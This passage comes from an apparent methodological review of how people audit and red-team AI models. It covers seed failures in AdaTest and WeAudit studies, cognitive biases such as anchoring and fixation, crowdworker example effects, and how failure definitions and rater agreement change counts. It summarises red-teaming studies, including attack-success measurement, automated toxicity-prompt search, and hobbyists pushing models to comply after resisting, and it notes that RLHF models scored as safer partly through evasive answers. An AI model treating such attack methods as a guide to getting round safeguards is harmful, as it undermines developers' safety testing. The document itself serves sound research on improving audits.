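### Six practitioners with different starting points

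The auditors in the second study were six employees of a technology company, including software engineers and project managers. Rastogi and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one of two tasks. After an introduction and some practice, each person audited alone for 30 minutes.

Three people audited a commercial sentiment classifier for bias about people's identities. They received 13 topic folders, drawn from earlier research on such bias, on subjects like age, ability and body type. Some folders already held passing and failing tests. One seed failure was the sentence "I am a garbage collector", which the classifier had labelled negative.

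Three other people audited a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3. They received two seed failures and no folders. In one failure, the bot denied that psychiatrists need a licence to practise. An answer counted as a failure if it was very likely false. The tool's suggestions also came from GPT-3, so GPT-3 was being used to find its own mistakes.

| Average per person | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
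|---|---|---|
| Failing tests saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passing tests saved | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Folders created | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Failures from tests the auditor wrote | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Failures from "more like these" suggestions | 11.6 | 5 |
| Failures from templates describing the test | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| Failures from the template with a gap to fill | 0 | 6 |

The sources in the classifier column add up to 27.3, not the 27.6 failures reported. Rastogi and colleagues seem to have rounded their averages down, so an average of three whole numbers can only end in .0, .3 or .6. The 10.1 is therefore probably a typo for 10.3, which would explain the difference.

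The groups differed most clearly in how they began. The auditors with folders skipped open exploration, in which an auditor tries things to see what happens. Each picked a folder and wrote tests for it based on what they knew about bias in algorithms, working mostly top-down from hypotheses to tests. The bot's auditors had to find their own starting points. One saw a children's maths textbook nearby and asked the bot simple sums. Another asked for the best restaurant in Seattle, as they would normally ask a search engine. As the half hour went on, this group took more of its ideas from surprises among the tool's suggestions. One auditor, while working on another kind of failure, noticed that the bot sometimes just repeated the question as its answer, and opened a new folder for that.

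The auditors with folders generalised from their seeds. One had seen several failures, decided that the classifier treated any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative, and asked for sentences that explained a situation and mentioned a criminal record. This produced eight failing tests. Another had seen the classifier mark a sentence about helping homeless people as negative, applied the idea to IT work, and wrote "He teaches programming to homeless kids." Some of the failures, such as those about Catholicism and abortion, had seldom been reported in earlier research.

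The group given more known failures found more failures and fewer new topics, but the table can't isolate the effect of the known failures because the groups also had different models, tasks and rules for what counted as a failure. Identity bias in the classifier may also have been easier to find than false answers from GPT-3. The figure of 3.3 folders excludes the 13 that were there at the start, so it isn't evidence of a narrower search. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the many "not sure" verdicts on the bot to open-ended questions.

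Besides providing examples, the 13 folders directed the auditors to particular kinds of harm, much as a narrow brief does, and empty folders might have had the same effect.

Each group had only three people, and their averages of 5.6 and 7.3 self-written failures come from totals of 17 and 22 tests. One auditor with one good idea could produce that difference. To isolate the effect of seeds, an experimenter would have to keep the model, the task and the rule the same, show the known failures to a random half of a much larger group, and have someone who doesn't know which half is which sort the results into failure modes.

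### Confirming a hunch

Some auditors in both groups collected only evidence that supported their hypothesis. One suspected that the classifier was biased against Mormons and asked the tool for sentences that showed bias against them. The classifier might have labeled such sentences negative because of their hostile wording, so the auditor also needed sentences that mentioned Mormons without hostility to test whether the mention itself made the difference. Two of the bot's auditors believed it could not do arithmetic and did not save the sums it got right. One of them kept lengthening the same sum, with additions such as "+ 5", until the bot failed.

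Rastogi and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs. It distorts the auditor's record of tests as well as her opinion. If the bot gets six sums in ten wrong and she saves only those six, the bot will look from her folder as if it always fails. No one can work out a success rate from saved tests alone, so the 19.6 failures and 21.3 passes in the table do not mean that the bot failed about half the time.

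AdaTest's loop makes this easier to do, because it puts the most likely failures at the top of the list and the auditor seldom reads far down. Sorting tests this way is sensible for finding failures, but it makes it hard to learn how far a failure mode extends, because the auditor sees few of the tests that the model is likely to pass.

Auditors can show this bias without being given known failures. One of the two arithmetic auditors got the idea from the maths textbook. A seed could still make the bias worse, because it gives the auditor a first hypothesis and some evidence for it. This effect differs from the fixation that psychologists study, in which people reuse an example's features in what they make. Not every auditor showed the bias. One thought the bot was usually right about travel, and checked by requesting questions about one place after another.

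### Opinions saved as failures

The bot's auditors were supposed to save answers that were very likely false, but they also saved answers to questions of taste. The bot said the best band was probably Radiohead and recommended eggs as the best breakfast. Neither answer is false in any ordinary sense. The instructions said the bot could answer "it depends" when a question had no clear answer, and the auditors may have concluded that it should never commit to an answer. The seed about psychiatrists may also have encouraged them, because its question began with "Do you think", which sounds like a request for the bot's opinion.

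Rastogi and colleagues treat these answers as possible signs of a preference for Western culture. That may be a fair complaint about the bot, but it applies a different rule from the one the auditors had. When the bot named the Alps as the most popular place for a skiing holiday, the auditor marked the answer "not sure". Another auditor might therefore have marked some of the 19.6 failures as doubtful, or some of the 6.3 doubtful cases as failures.

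### Who thought of the test?

Templates also complicate the counts. The label "self-generated" is meant for tests that the same person thought of and wrote, but with a template, the auditor thinks of the test and the language model writes it. One auditor asked for recent news about female priests, expecting the news to be neutral in tone and suspecting that the classifier might be biased about gender. Two of the sentences the model wrote failed.

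One of the failing sentences in the study, probably from this request, was about an elderly female priest who remembered marching in protest during the Vietnam War. The auditor had asked for the priest, but the language model added the protest and the war. The failing test alone doesn't show whether the classifier reacted to the priest, which would confirm the auditor's idea, or to the war, which would be a failure she had not been looking for.

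The share of failures counted as self-generated depends on whether template-made tests are included. If only self-written tests count, the share is about 20% for the classifier and 37% for the bot. Including template-made tests raises these shares to about 58% and 75%. It is better to report template-made failures separately, as Rastogi and colleagues did.

### Later studies of people

*WeAudit* (2025) describes an audit in which people could see known failures, though they were auditing an image generator rather than a language model. Forty-five students spent 40 minutes looking for harmful biases and could open any of 50 worked examples from earlier expert audits. Each example showed the prompts and images, explained the harm, and encouraged students to think of something similar from their own lives. Students who opened more examples reported more harms per prompt, with a strong correlation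 of 0.769.

This doesn't show that examples make better auditors, because keen students may have both opened more examples and reported more. A variation on a known failure is also likely to fail, which raises the reporting rate without revealing a new failure mode. Students who had looked at many examples often submitted direct variations on them. One saw a comparison of "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles, then immediately submitted one of professional and unprofessional head-shots. But variations can also bring in things that the experts had no reason to think of. One of the heaviest users of the examples opened 27 and submitted nine reports, six of them about the student's own identity.

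In interviews and trials before the *WeAudit* study, two of eleven users read only the first few examples and based most of their prompts on them. An industry practitioner also said that a small, fixed set of examples tended to produce audits that resembled the examples. *WeAudit* therefore draws its examples at random and favours subjects the user has not yet reported on. These measures do for a person roughly what AdaTest's safeguards do for a language model. Even so, race and gender accounted for 69% of the tags that students used to name the groups affected. The study had no comparison group that worked without examples, so it is unknown whether the examples widened or narrowed the search.

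A larger and better-controlled experiment gave auditors suggestions instead of known failures. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students audit a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI suggestions and 12 minutes without, and about half had the suggestions first. With suggestions, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. But even without suggestions, the students as a group tried every kind of attack on the researchers' list and covered every type of failure. The suggestions therefore added no new categories, but they led more students to try the rarer attacks.

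Six students described something like anchoring, and one reported writing prompts in the AI's style after using a few of its suggestions. Prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session (12.9%) than without assistance (4.4%). Park and colleagues cautiously propose that students may have learned from the suggestions. But the students judged success themselves, and in the assisted session another AI system pointed out possible failures, so they may just have counted more answers as failures. The researchers had also demonstrated one or two attacks to everyone at the start, so even the students without AI help had seen an example.

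Results for AI auditors are also mixed. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), the effect of giving them extra material depended on the prompt, the model and the kind of material. The paper still predicts that well-formatted records of a target's past behaviour would help a capable enough auditor.

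## Why examples narrow or widen a search

After auditing a shopping assistant with AI suggestions, six students described something like anchoring. People often use that word for any influence a first example has on what follows, but psychologists distinguish several effects that could produce it. Four are relevant here: anchoring in the strict sense, fixation, blocked recall, and the habit of testing what one already expects. An organiser needs to know which effect is involved, because a remedy for one may not work for another. The classic evidence comes from people who estimated quantities, designed cups, recalled words or tested software, so applying it to model audits is an inference.

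### Starting from a number

In the strict sense, anchoring is the pull of a starting value on a numerical estimate. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people, asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asking them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

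In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman ran a fuller experiment, which included a questionnaire without anchors for comparison. A forum post, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?*, says that 156 Berkeley students estimated 15 quantities, including the length of the Mississippi. According to *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, the median estimate was 300 miles among students first asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those asked the same question with 2,000 miles. Anchoring was also one of ten effects, out of 13 tested, that replicated consistently in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples.

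People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same product in ascending order. The students had time to multiply only the first few numbers and guess from there. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one.

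Psychologists disagree about whether self-generated anchors work differently from those an experimenter provides. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich report that participants described adjusting only from anchors they generated themselves. For example, someone might estimate the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water. Their follow-up, *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), found that people tend to adjust too little. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) replied that people also adjust from provided anchors, but this is harder to detect because they are unsure whether to adjust up or down.

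*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hurrying people leaves their estimates closer to the anchor, as it should if anchoring occurs because people stop adjusting too early. Four studies with 898 participants found no such effect, and the two that used a visual scale or a choice between two options found no anchoring at all. The cause of anchoring is therefore unsettled, and an organiser cannot tell from this research whether auditors stick more closely to a seed failure or to their own first idea.

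Strict anchoring affects numerical estimates, so it probably has little to do with how an auditor chooses the next question for a model. It is more likely to matter when the auditor rates how harmful an answer is or guesses how often the model fails. If Marta's brief had said that the assistant got nine in ten holiday questions wrong, that figure might have influenced her own guess at the failure rate, even if it didn't change what she asked.

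### Copying the example

Jansson and Smith (1991) ran the best-known demonstration of fixation, the reuse of an example's features in something new. They gave engineering designers problems with or without a sample solution. One problem was to design a spill-proof coffee cup. The instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the sample design had them, and designers who had seen it were more likely to include them.

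Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) used a simpler task, in which people invented creatures for another planet. People who first saw examples that all had four legs, antennae and a tail drew more creatures with those features than people who saw no examples. Asking them to make their creatures as different as possible from the examples did not remove the effect, so an organiser who adds "but don't just repeat these" to a brief may not solve the problem.

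Copying some features of a seed failure is useful in an audit. Some features cause the failure, and others are incidental. The Easter Monday answer went wrong because of the public holiday, but the question was also short, factual and about the calendar. An auditor who varies the holiday is investigating the failure mode, but if all her tests are short factual questions about the library's rules, she may have copied incidental features without meaning to.

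### Losing the rest of the list

People who are given part of a list as a reminder often recall less of the rest. Psychologists call this part-list cuing. In a 1968 experiment by Slamecka, people studied lists of words, and those who then got a few of the words as cues recalled fewer of the others than people who got no cues. One explanation is that the cue words come to mind so easily that they crowd out the others. Another is that they disrupt the order in which people would have searched their memory.

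An experienced auditor may arrive with a dozen weaknesses in mind. If she first reads a brief that lists five of them, she might recall fewer of the other seven than she would have without it. This would give an organiser another reason to let her finish her own list before showing her any known failures. The effect should mostly concern experts, because beginners don't start with such a list.

This effect is the hardest of the four to apply to audits. Slamecka's participants recalled a fixed list they had just learned, while an auditor also invents new tests. A known failure can even remind her of a related one.

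### Testing what one expects

Testers tend to try cases that fit their expectations, a habit known as positive test bias. Teasley and colleagues (1994) studied it in people testing software against a written specification. The testers mostly chose inputs that the specification covered, although programs often break on unexpected input.

The habit could raise or lower the number of failures found. A software tester who expects the program to work will choose ordinary inputs and may find too few failures. An auditor with a seed failure expects the model to fail, so she picks cases where failure is likely and may find many. To check a hunch that the assistant doesn't know about public holidays, Marta should also ask about an ordinary Tuesday, because a wrong answer there would mean that holidays weren't the problem.

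### Question writers and their instructions

Experiments with people who write language data come closer to auditing, since auditors also write inputs for a language model from a brief. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 benchmarks, which are sets of questions used to measure how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the questions from instructions that contained a few examples. For each benchmark, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples, such as "How many points", and searched for it in the crowdworkers' questions.

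On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions that crowdworkers wrote. Sometimes the pattern was more common in the crowdworkers' questions than in the examples. In the Quoref benchmark, about 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words, compared with about 59% of the crowdworkers' questions.

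These figures alone don't show that the examples caused the pattern. In a set of questions about the duration of events, 88% began with "How long", as did all three examples, but that is also the natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected responses from ten graduate students in language technology, who were asked to write five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with or without examples.

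| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration questions using "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Quoref-style questions using "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Different patterns in the duration questions | 4 | 10 |
| Different patterns in the Quoref-style questions | 5 | 9 |

The differences are large and appear in both tasks, but the sample is tiny, and the paper doesn't say whether the same students wrote under both conditions. The 38% in the second column suggests that much of the pattern came from the task itself.

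Repeated wording is also different from repeated content. "How long did the siege last?" and "For how much time did the siege go on?" are different patterns that probably test the same ability, while two questions that begin with "How long" could test different knowledge, such as medieval history and cooking. The experiment shows that examples narrow how people phrase their questions, but it doesn't show that people would find fewer failure modes.

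The narrowing can still distort what a test measures. When Parmar and colleagues trained a model on only the questions in a numerical benchmark that followed the pattern, it scored 75.7 on new questions with the pattern and 31.8 on questions without it. The gap nearly always shrank when they trained on all the questions, and larger models were generally less sensitive to the pattern. The models in this study are small by today's standards, but a developer could still make a similar mistake by using the failures from one audit to correct a model and then auditing it again with the same seeds. The second audit might show a large improvement that doesn't extend to differently worded questions.

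### Plain examples, varied examples and none

*Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki, 2017) provides the best controlled comparison of different kinds of example. Crowdworkers rewrote sentences, such as questions about university courses, without changing the meaning. They saw either no examples or two, and the examples differed in whether they replaced words, rearranged the sentence, or did both. Each worker could take part in only one condition, and each condition produced 200 paraphrases.

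The researchers judged by hand whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. They measured variety with PINC, a score that is higher when a paraphrase shares fewer words and phrases with the original.

| Examples shown | Correct (%) | PINC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 63 |
| Two that only replaced words | 90 | 55 |
| One that replaced words, one that rearranged the sentence | 89 | 58 |
| Two that each did both | 74 | 68 |

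Plain examples led to less varied paraphrases that usually kept the meaning, and richer ones led to more varied paraphrases that changed it more often. The differences in variety and meaning between the richest and plainest examples were both statistically significant. With no examples, both results fell in between, but neither differed significantly from those with the richest examples. This is good evidence that the kind of example matters, but only weak evidence that rich examples produce more variety than no examples.

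Changing the sentences that workers started from increased the variety of their paraphrases more than changing what they earned a bonus for. Workers who earned a bonus for paraphrases that nobody else had written scored 69 for variety, against 68 for workers who earned one for matching somebody else's. When workers rewrote other workers' paraphrases instead of the original sentence, variety rose to 74, although only 68% of the results still meant the same as the original.

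An organiser who wants variety might therefore do better to change the examples than to pay for originality. But unlike these workers, an auditor sees the model's answer immediately. If a copied attack succeeds, that encourages her to copy it again, so varied examples may have less influence after the first few tests.

### Forbidding the obvious

Another way to get variety is to ban words that people have already used. *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity* (Larson, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 2004 game in which two players label a picture. When they agree on a word, later players can't use it for that picture. Larson and colleagues adapted the idea to whole sentences. After each round of writing, a simple statistical model picks out the words most typical of each kind of request, and the next workers can't use them.

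Workers asked to rephrase "What is the capital of Florida?" stayed close to the original when no words were banned. When they couldn't use "Florida", they wrote "the sunshine state", and when they couldn't use "what", they had to restructure the sentence. In one collection of requests to a virtual assistant, the vocabulary grew from 946 different words with no ban to 1,345 with six banned words. Vocabulary grew less in most of the other collections.

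Larson and colleagues also gave the sentences to BERT, a language model they had trained to recognise what a user wants. Its accuracy on flight-booking requests fell from 88% with no banned words to 55% with two. On the other collections it fell by 2 to 13 percentage points. BERT correctly classified "how much in taxes will i owe" but not "how much do i owe uncle sam?" In an audit, the second question would be a failing test. The ban led people to write sentences that exposed failures ordinary paraphrasing had missed, although nobody had asked them to look for any.

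Banning words led to some odd sentences. One worker asked when their car needed "new shoes", presumably because "tires" was on the list. Larson and colleagues suggest that two banned words may be enough, since the sentences sometimes became stranger as the list grew. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) describes a stricter scheme that added five to seven banned words each round and gave workers an optional challenge to avoid another habit that an expert had noticed in their writing.

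Banning words produces a different kind of variety from changing the sentence that people start from. A model trained on sentences from varied starting points got 81% of the sentences written under a ban right, while a model trained on sentences written under a ban got 98% of them right. Training on a mixture of methods gave at least 97% accuracy on every test set. An organiser could likewise use both methods.

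Suggestions can also make people's writing more varied. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) reports that crowdworkers wrote more varied paraphrases both when they saw a cloud of recommended words and when they were told not to use certain words.

AI writers may respond to word bans differently from people. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023), banning certain words enlarged the vocabulary of both people and ChatGPT, but only people's sentence structures became more varied. ChatGPT's sentence structures were already more varied than people's before the ban, and the version tested is now old.

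A ban specifies exactly what to avoid, so it works where a general request for novelty may not. But banning a word doesn't rule out a failure mode. If the library forbade Marta to write "holiday", she could ask about 25 December and save the same failure again. Closing a topic after a few failures would make more sense in an audit, provided that somebody sorts the failures during the audit.

### "Shall" and "might"

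A brief can narrow people's ideas even if it contains no examples. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, gave 42 postgraduates in Britain a list of 25 features for a health and fitness app, and an hour to design the app on paper. Half got the features as a list of requirements that "the system shall" meet, and the others got them as a list of ideas for what it "might" do. In a second experiment, 34 postgraduates in Finland got either the list of ideas or a list of requirements in order of priority. Two judges scored the anonymised designs from 1 to 5.

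| | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| Britain: requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Finland: ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Finland: requirements in order of priority | 2.06 | 3.12 |

Participants who saw the features described as requirements produced less original and more practical designs, and all four differences were statistically significant. Mohanani and colleagues suspected that these participants had fixated on the list, so they asked everyone how important the list had been in guiding their design. The answers accounted for part of the effect on practicality but hardly any of the effect on originality. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that wording affects designs than that fixation is the reason.

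The nearest equivalent in auditing is a brief that says what auditors must check rather than what they might look at. An original test is one other auditors wouldn't have thought of, and a practical test resembles something a member of the public might type. If the results carry over to auditing, firm wording would suit an organiser who wants to confirm a known risk, and tentative wording would suit one who wants to find unexpected ones.

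### What an example can add

The experiments on fixation and recall measure what people lose when they see an example, but usually leave out the ideas they would never have had without one. One example from a patron with little English would have shown Marta and Owen the failure mode they both missed. In the shopping-assistant experiment, AI suggestions led more students to try the rarer attacks.

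An example can also clarify a vague instruction. A crowdworker may not know what the organiser means by "harmful", and she may learn more from one example than from a paragraph of definition, although she may also assume that only that kind of harm counts. A beginner who doesn't know how to start can vary an example. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, AI attackers succeeded more often when their briefs contained examples, but a higher success rate doesn't mean that they found more kinds of failure.

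In their review of earlier design research, Mohanani and colleagues report that designers did better after seeing good examples than after seeing deliberately flawed ones or none. Common examples led to more fixation than unusual ones, and mechanical engineers fixated more than industrial designers.

### When each effect should be strongest

The table gives predictions for audits, based on how each effect works in other tasks.

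| Effect | Strongest when | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number | The auditor rates severity or estimates how often the model fails | Leave other people's ratings and failure rates out of the brief |
| Fixation | The examples are few, ordinary and alike | Show varied or unusual examples, or close topics already covered |
| Blocked recall | An expert reads part of a list she already knows | Have her write down her own ideas first |
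| Testing what one expects | The example suggests an obvious cause | Ask for some tests that the model should pass |

Extra examples won't help much if they all look alike. Parmar and colleagues found five benchmarks in which a pattern common in the instructions' examples was even more common in what crowdworkers wrote. Those benchmarks had between seven and 18 examples each, and the average across all the tasks was about eight. They recommend building a varied pool of examples as the work goes on and showing each person a different random selection. Individual auditors might still fixate on the examples they saw, but those examples would differ, so the group would cover more.

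Expertise should matter most in deciding when to show an example. Beginners probably need one at the start, since they have few ideas of their own for it to displace and may otherwise waste much of the session. Experts can begin without one. Mohanani and colleagues cite research in which expert designers were more sceptical of the requirements they were given than other designers were, so experts may also be better at disregarding an unhelpful example.

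### From these tasks to audits

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the examples given to human red-teamers and compared what they found. Feffer and colleagues rely on research about crowdwork, not red-teaming, to explain why examples might affect people. It is reasonable to infer that auditors will reuse the wording and topics of a seed failure, because people do this in widely different tasks. They may also find fewer failure modes as a result, but this is much less certain because it depends on what they would have tried without the seed and how they respond when an attempt doesn't work.

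*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) describes a hacking experiment whose design could help fill the gap. Participants had to find a hidden item on a company's web server. One group saw log files that repeatedly mentioned a page with no weakness, and the other saw no logs. The hypothesis was that hackers are more likely to attack a service if they have seen it mentioned, even without other evidence that it is worth attacking.

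The equivalent in a randomised test of seeds on auditors would be a seed failure that the developer has already fixed. Auditors who weren't given the seed would read something else about the model, of the same length, so that both groups read the same amount. Comparing how long each group spent on the fixed failure would show how strongly the seed drew auditors' attention, and comparing how many other failure modes each group found would show how many the seed caused auditors to miss.

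## How the definition of failure decides what is counted

Before anyone can compare what two groups of auditors found, someone has to decide which of the model's answers were failures. The brief may define failure in one sentence, but whoever does the counting has to settle five things: what behaviour counts, such as stating a falsehood or revealing private information; how serious or how likely it must be; how much the context matters, meaning who asked, why, and who will see the answer; which person or program will judge the answers; and how to handle doubtful cases.

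The threshold for counting text as toxic can look arbitrary. In one experiment in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a program that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and they counted any text it rated at 10% or above. Less than 1% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2-xl wrote without special prompting met that threshold. A threshold of 50% would have counted the same number of sentences or fewer.

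Context is harder to write into a definition of failure. One of the red-teamers interviewed by Inie and colleagues thought that a rude answer in a private chat was not a big problem, since only the person who provoked it would see it. The same answer from a bot that posts on social media could insult somebody else. Inie and colleagues add that the effort needed to provoke a failure matters for some harms but not for others. A user who has goaded a model for twenty turns will hardly be shocked when it swears at her, but revealing sensitive information is still a harm even if it takes twenty turns.

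### Ten answers from the library

Suppose the library from the earlier example collects ten of its assistant's answers and considers three rules for deciding which ones fail. Under the accuracy rule, an answer fails if it contains a false statement. Under the harm rule, it fails if it could damage someone's health or privacy, or is unsuitable for the person who asked. Under the service rule, it fails if the patron doesn't get the correct information or the kind of book she asked for.

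| The assistant's answer | Accuracy | Harm | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the library is open on Easter Monday, when it is closed | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Explains correctly how to join, but overstates the number of books | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Correctly lists the books a neighbour has on loan | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gives the correct dose of a painkiller | Pass | Doubtful | Pass |
| Gives twice the safe dose of a painkiller | Fail | Fail | Fail |
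| Suggests a gory thriller to a nine-year-old who wants a scary book | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Refuses to say how to renew a card | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Recommends a novel that does not exist | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Answers a question in clumsy English about renewing a card with correct directions to the car park | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Invents a medieval siege for a pupil's homework | Fail | Pass | Fail |
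| **Failures** | **5** | **3** | **6** |

A library could reasonably use any of the three rules. The accuracy and harm rules count similar numbers of failures but have only one in common, the double dose. Nine of the ten answers fail under at least one rule.

People could also disagree about how to apply each rule. If the library ignored false statements that don't affect the answer to the question, the overstated number of books would pass and the count of accuracy failures would fall to four. The thriller fails only because of the reader's age. A pharmacist might call the correct painkiller dose harmless, while a librarian might object that the assistant can't know what else the patron is taking.

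The painkiller answer also shows that there is no neutral way to count a doubtful case. Under the harm rule, the failure rate is 40% if the library counts the answer as a failure, 30% if it counts it as a pass, and 33% (three of nine) if it leaves it out. A separate "not sure" label, like the one in AdaTest++, at least lets a reader work out all three figures.

### Searching by one rule and counting by another

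The definition of failure guides what auditors look for. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, briefs that included a definition had a somewhat lower success rate, though the cause is unclear. After the search, the definition also determines which of the saved answers count as failures. Different people often do the searching and the counting, and they may not use the same definition.

Owen searched for anything that could mislead or harm the public. If the library counted only answers that contradict its printed rules, which was Marta's definition, it would probably discard all ten of his failures, because those rules don't cover medicines or medieval sieges. The reverse mismatch is easier to miss. The library could judge Marta's answers by Owen's broad definition and keep all 24 of her failures, since wrong opening hours mislead people. The audit would look broad but contain no breaches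 of privacy, because Marta never asked about her neighbours.

Reviewers can still use a broader rule to find failures that an auditor saw and passed. If the library had kept the responses Marta passed as well as those she failed, a reviewer could find the one that mentions a canal guide that doesn't exist.

Automated exercises can have the same split. In the toxicity experiment, Casper and colleagues used classifiers to guide the search for prompts that would make GPT-2-xl write something toxic. They then counted the results with the original toxicity program, which stood in for a human judge. The classifiers had learned from that program's labels but recognised only 76% of toxic sentences in a test. The search still worked, and 31% of the answers to the new prompts were toxic by the original program's standard. But it could not reward kinds of toxicity that the classifiers missed.

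### How far raters agree

In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and measured the success of attacks in several ways. Crowdworkers rated their own attacks from 0 to 4. Their ratings bunched at the two ends, and they reported success about 35% of the time. A separate model, trained on the workers' choices of the more harmful of two answers, scored every answer in a conversation, and the researchers took the worst score. Later, three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks on the workers' scale.

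To measure agreement, the researchers used Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the fact that raters will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the worker and the three reviewers together, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, counting 3 and 4 as success and the rest as failure. Among the reviewers alone, with two categories, it was 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement.

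A rough conversion to rates of agreement makes these values easier to interpret. If raters called 35% of the attacks successful, two of them would agree by chance about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agreed about 77% of the time and disagreed about whether the attack had worked in nearly one conversation in four.

Agreement improved when the researchers left out the rating of the worker who had made the attack. She knew what she had been trying to achieve, so she may have judged the answer against her plan, while the reviewers had only the conversation to judge. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether some of their crowdworkers knew enough to judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and several people without that knowledge could all mistake convincing nonsense for a dangerous answer.

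The choice of measure also changed a main result of the study. The workers' own ratings showed no clear link between a model's size and how easy it was to attack, but by the scoring model's ratings, models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. This method trains a model to give answers that earn a high score. The training had used the same kind of score as the study, and Ganguli and colleagues say they expected these models to do well on it by design. Workers did not report less success against the larger ones, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that they were safer.

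The models were hardest to attack when the system generated 16 answers and kept the two least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that these models did so well because their answers were evasive. An evasive answer passes under the library's harm rule but fails under its service rule.

### Failure modes and obedience

Some raters disagree because they have different goals. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people between December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The professional red-teamers among them were looking for failure modes, while the hobbyists often wanted the model to obey.

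The two aims can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. One interviewee got a model to explain how to raise the dead. A hobbyist would count this as a clear success, because the model resisted and then complied. A professional might record that the safeguards failed, but nobody can do any harm with the instructions. A model that gives worse answers to some groups of people than to others has a failure mode that doesn't involve obedience, so a hobbyist who was trying to make the model obey would have no reason to count it.

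Some of the interviewees also disagreed about whether the best-known failures mattered. One thought offensive language was a commercial problem for companies that use models in customer service, but doubted it mattered beyond that. Another didn't care whether a model would say racist things, only whether its developer could stop it from doing something when they tried. Several of the harms most often mentioned, such as misinformation and automated hacking, had little to do with offensive language. If an organiser had asked them all to "find harmful outputs", they would have reported different things, and the differences would have reflected the testers' views more than the model's behaviour.

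Red-teamers' aims also affect when they stop. Hobbyists usually stopped once an output was good enough, and many kept no organised record of what they had tried, so nobody could calculate their success rate. Even people who repeat an attack may overgeneralise from the result. One interviewee described people who get 12 toxic outputs from 100 tries at the same prompt and conclude that the model is 12% toxic, when they have measured only how often that prompt works.

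### When a labeller changes her mind

A single judge can also be inconsistent. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes while she sorts examples into it. Somebody labelling email as spam may not think about newsletters until she sees one, and what she then decides may conflict with the labels she already gave similar messages.

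The slides *better machine learning through data* describe a test of how common it is for people to move the boundary of a category as they label. Nine experts in machine learning labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave a page the same label 81.7% of the time. Some of the changes could have been slips, but random slips should go in both directions about equally often. For six of the nine experts, the imbalance between the two directions was statistically significant, so these experts had probably moved the boundary.

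These experts were sorting pages rather than a model's failures, but auditors' standards should be at least as likely to shift. An auditor often starts with no examples of serious failures and may save every slightly wrong answer. After she has seen the assistant recommend a double dose of painkillers, she may no longer think a mistake about the number of books is worth saving. Or she may become stricter, because finding one failure makes her notice milder versions of it. Either way, she could save more or fewer failures per hour even though the model has not changed. An organiser who compared the two halves of a session, for instance to see whether a seed failure had helped, could mistake a change in the auditor's standard for a change in what she was finding.

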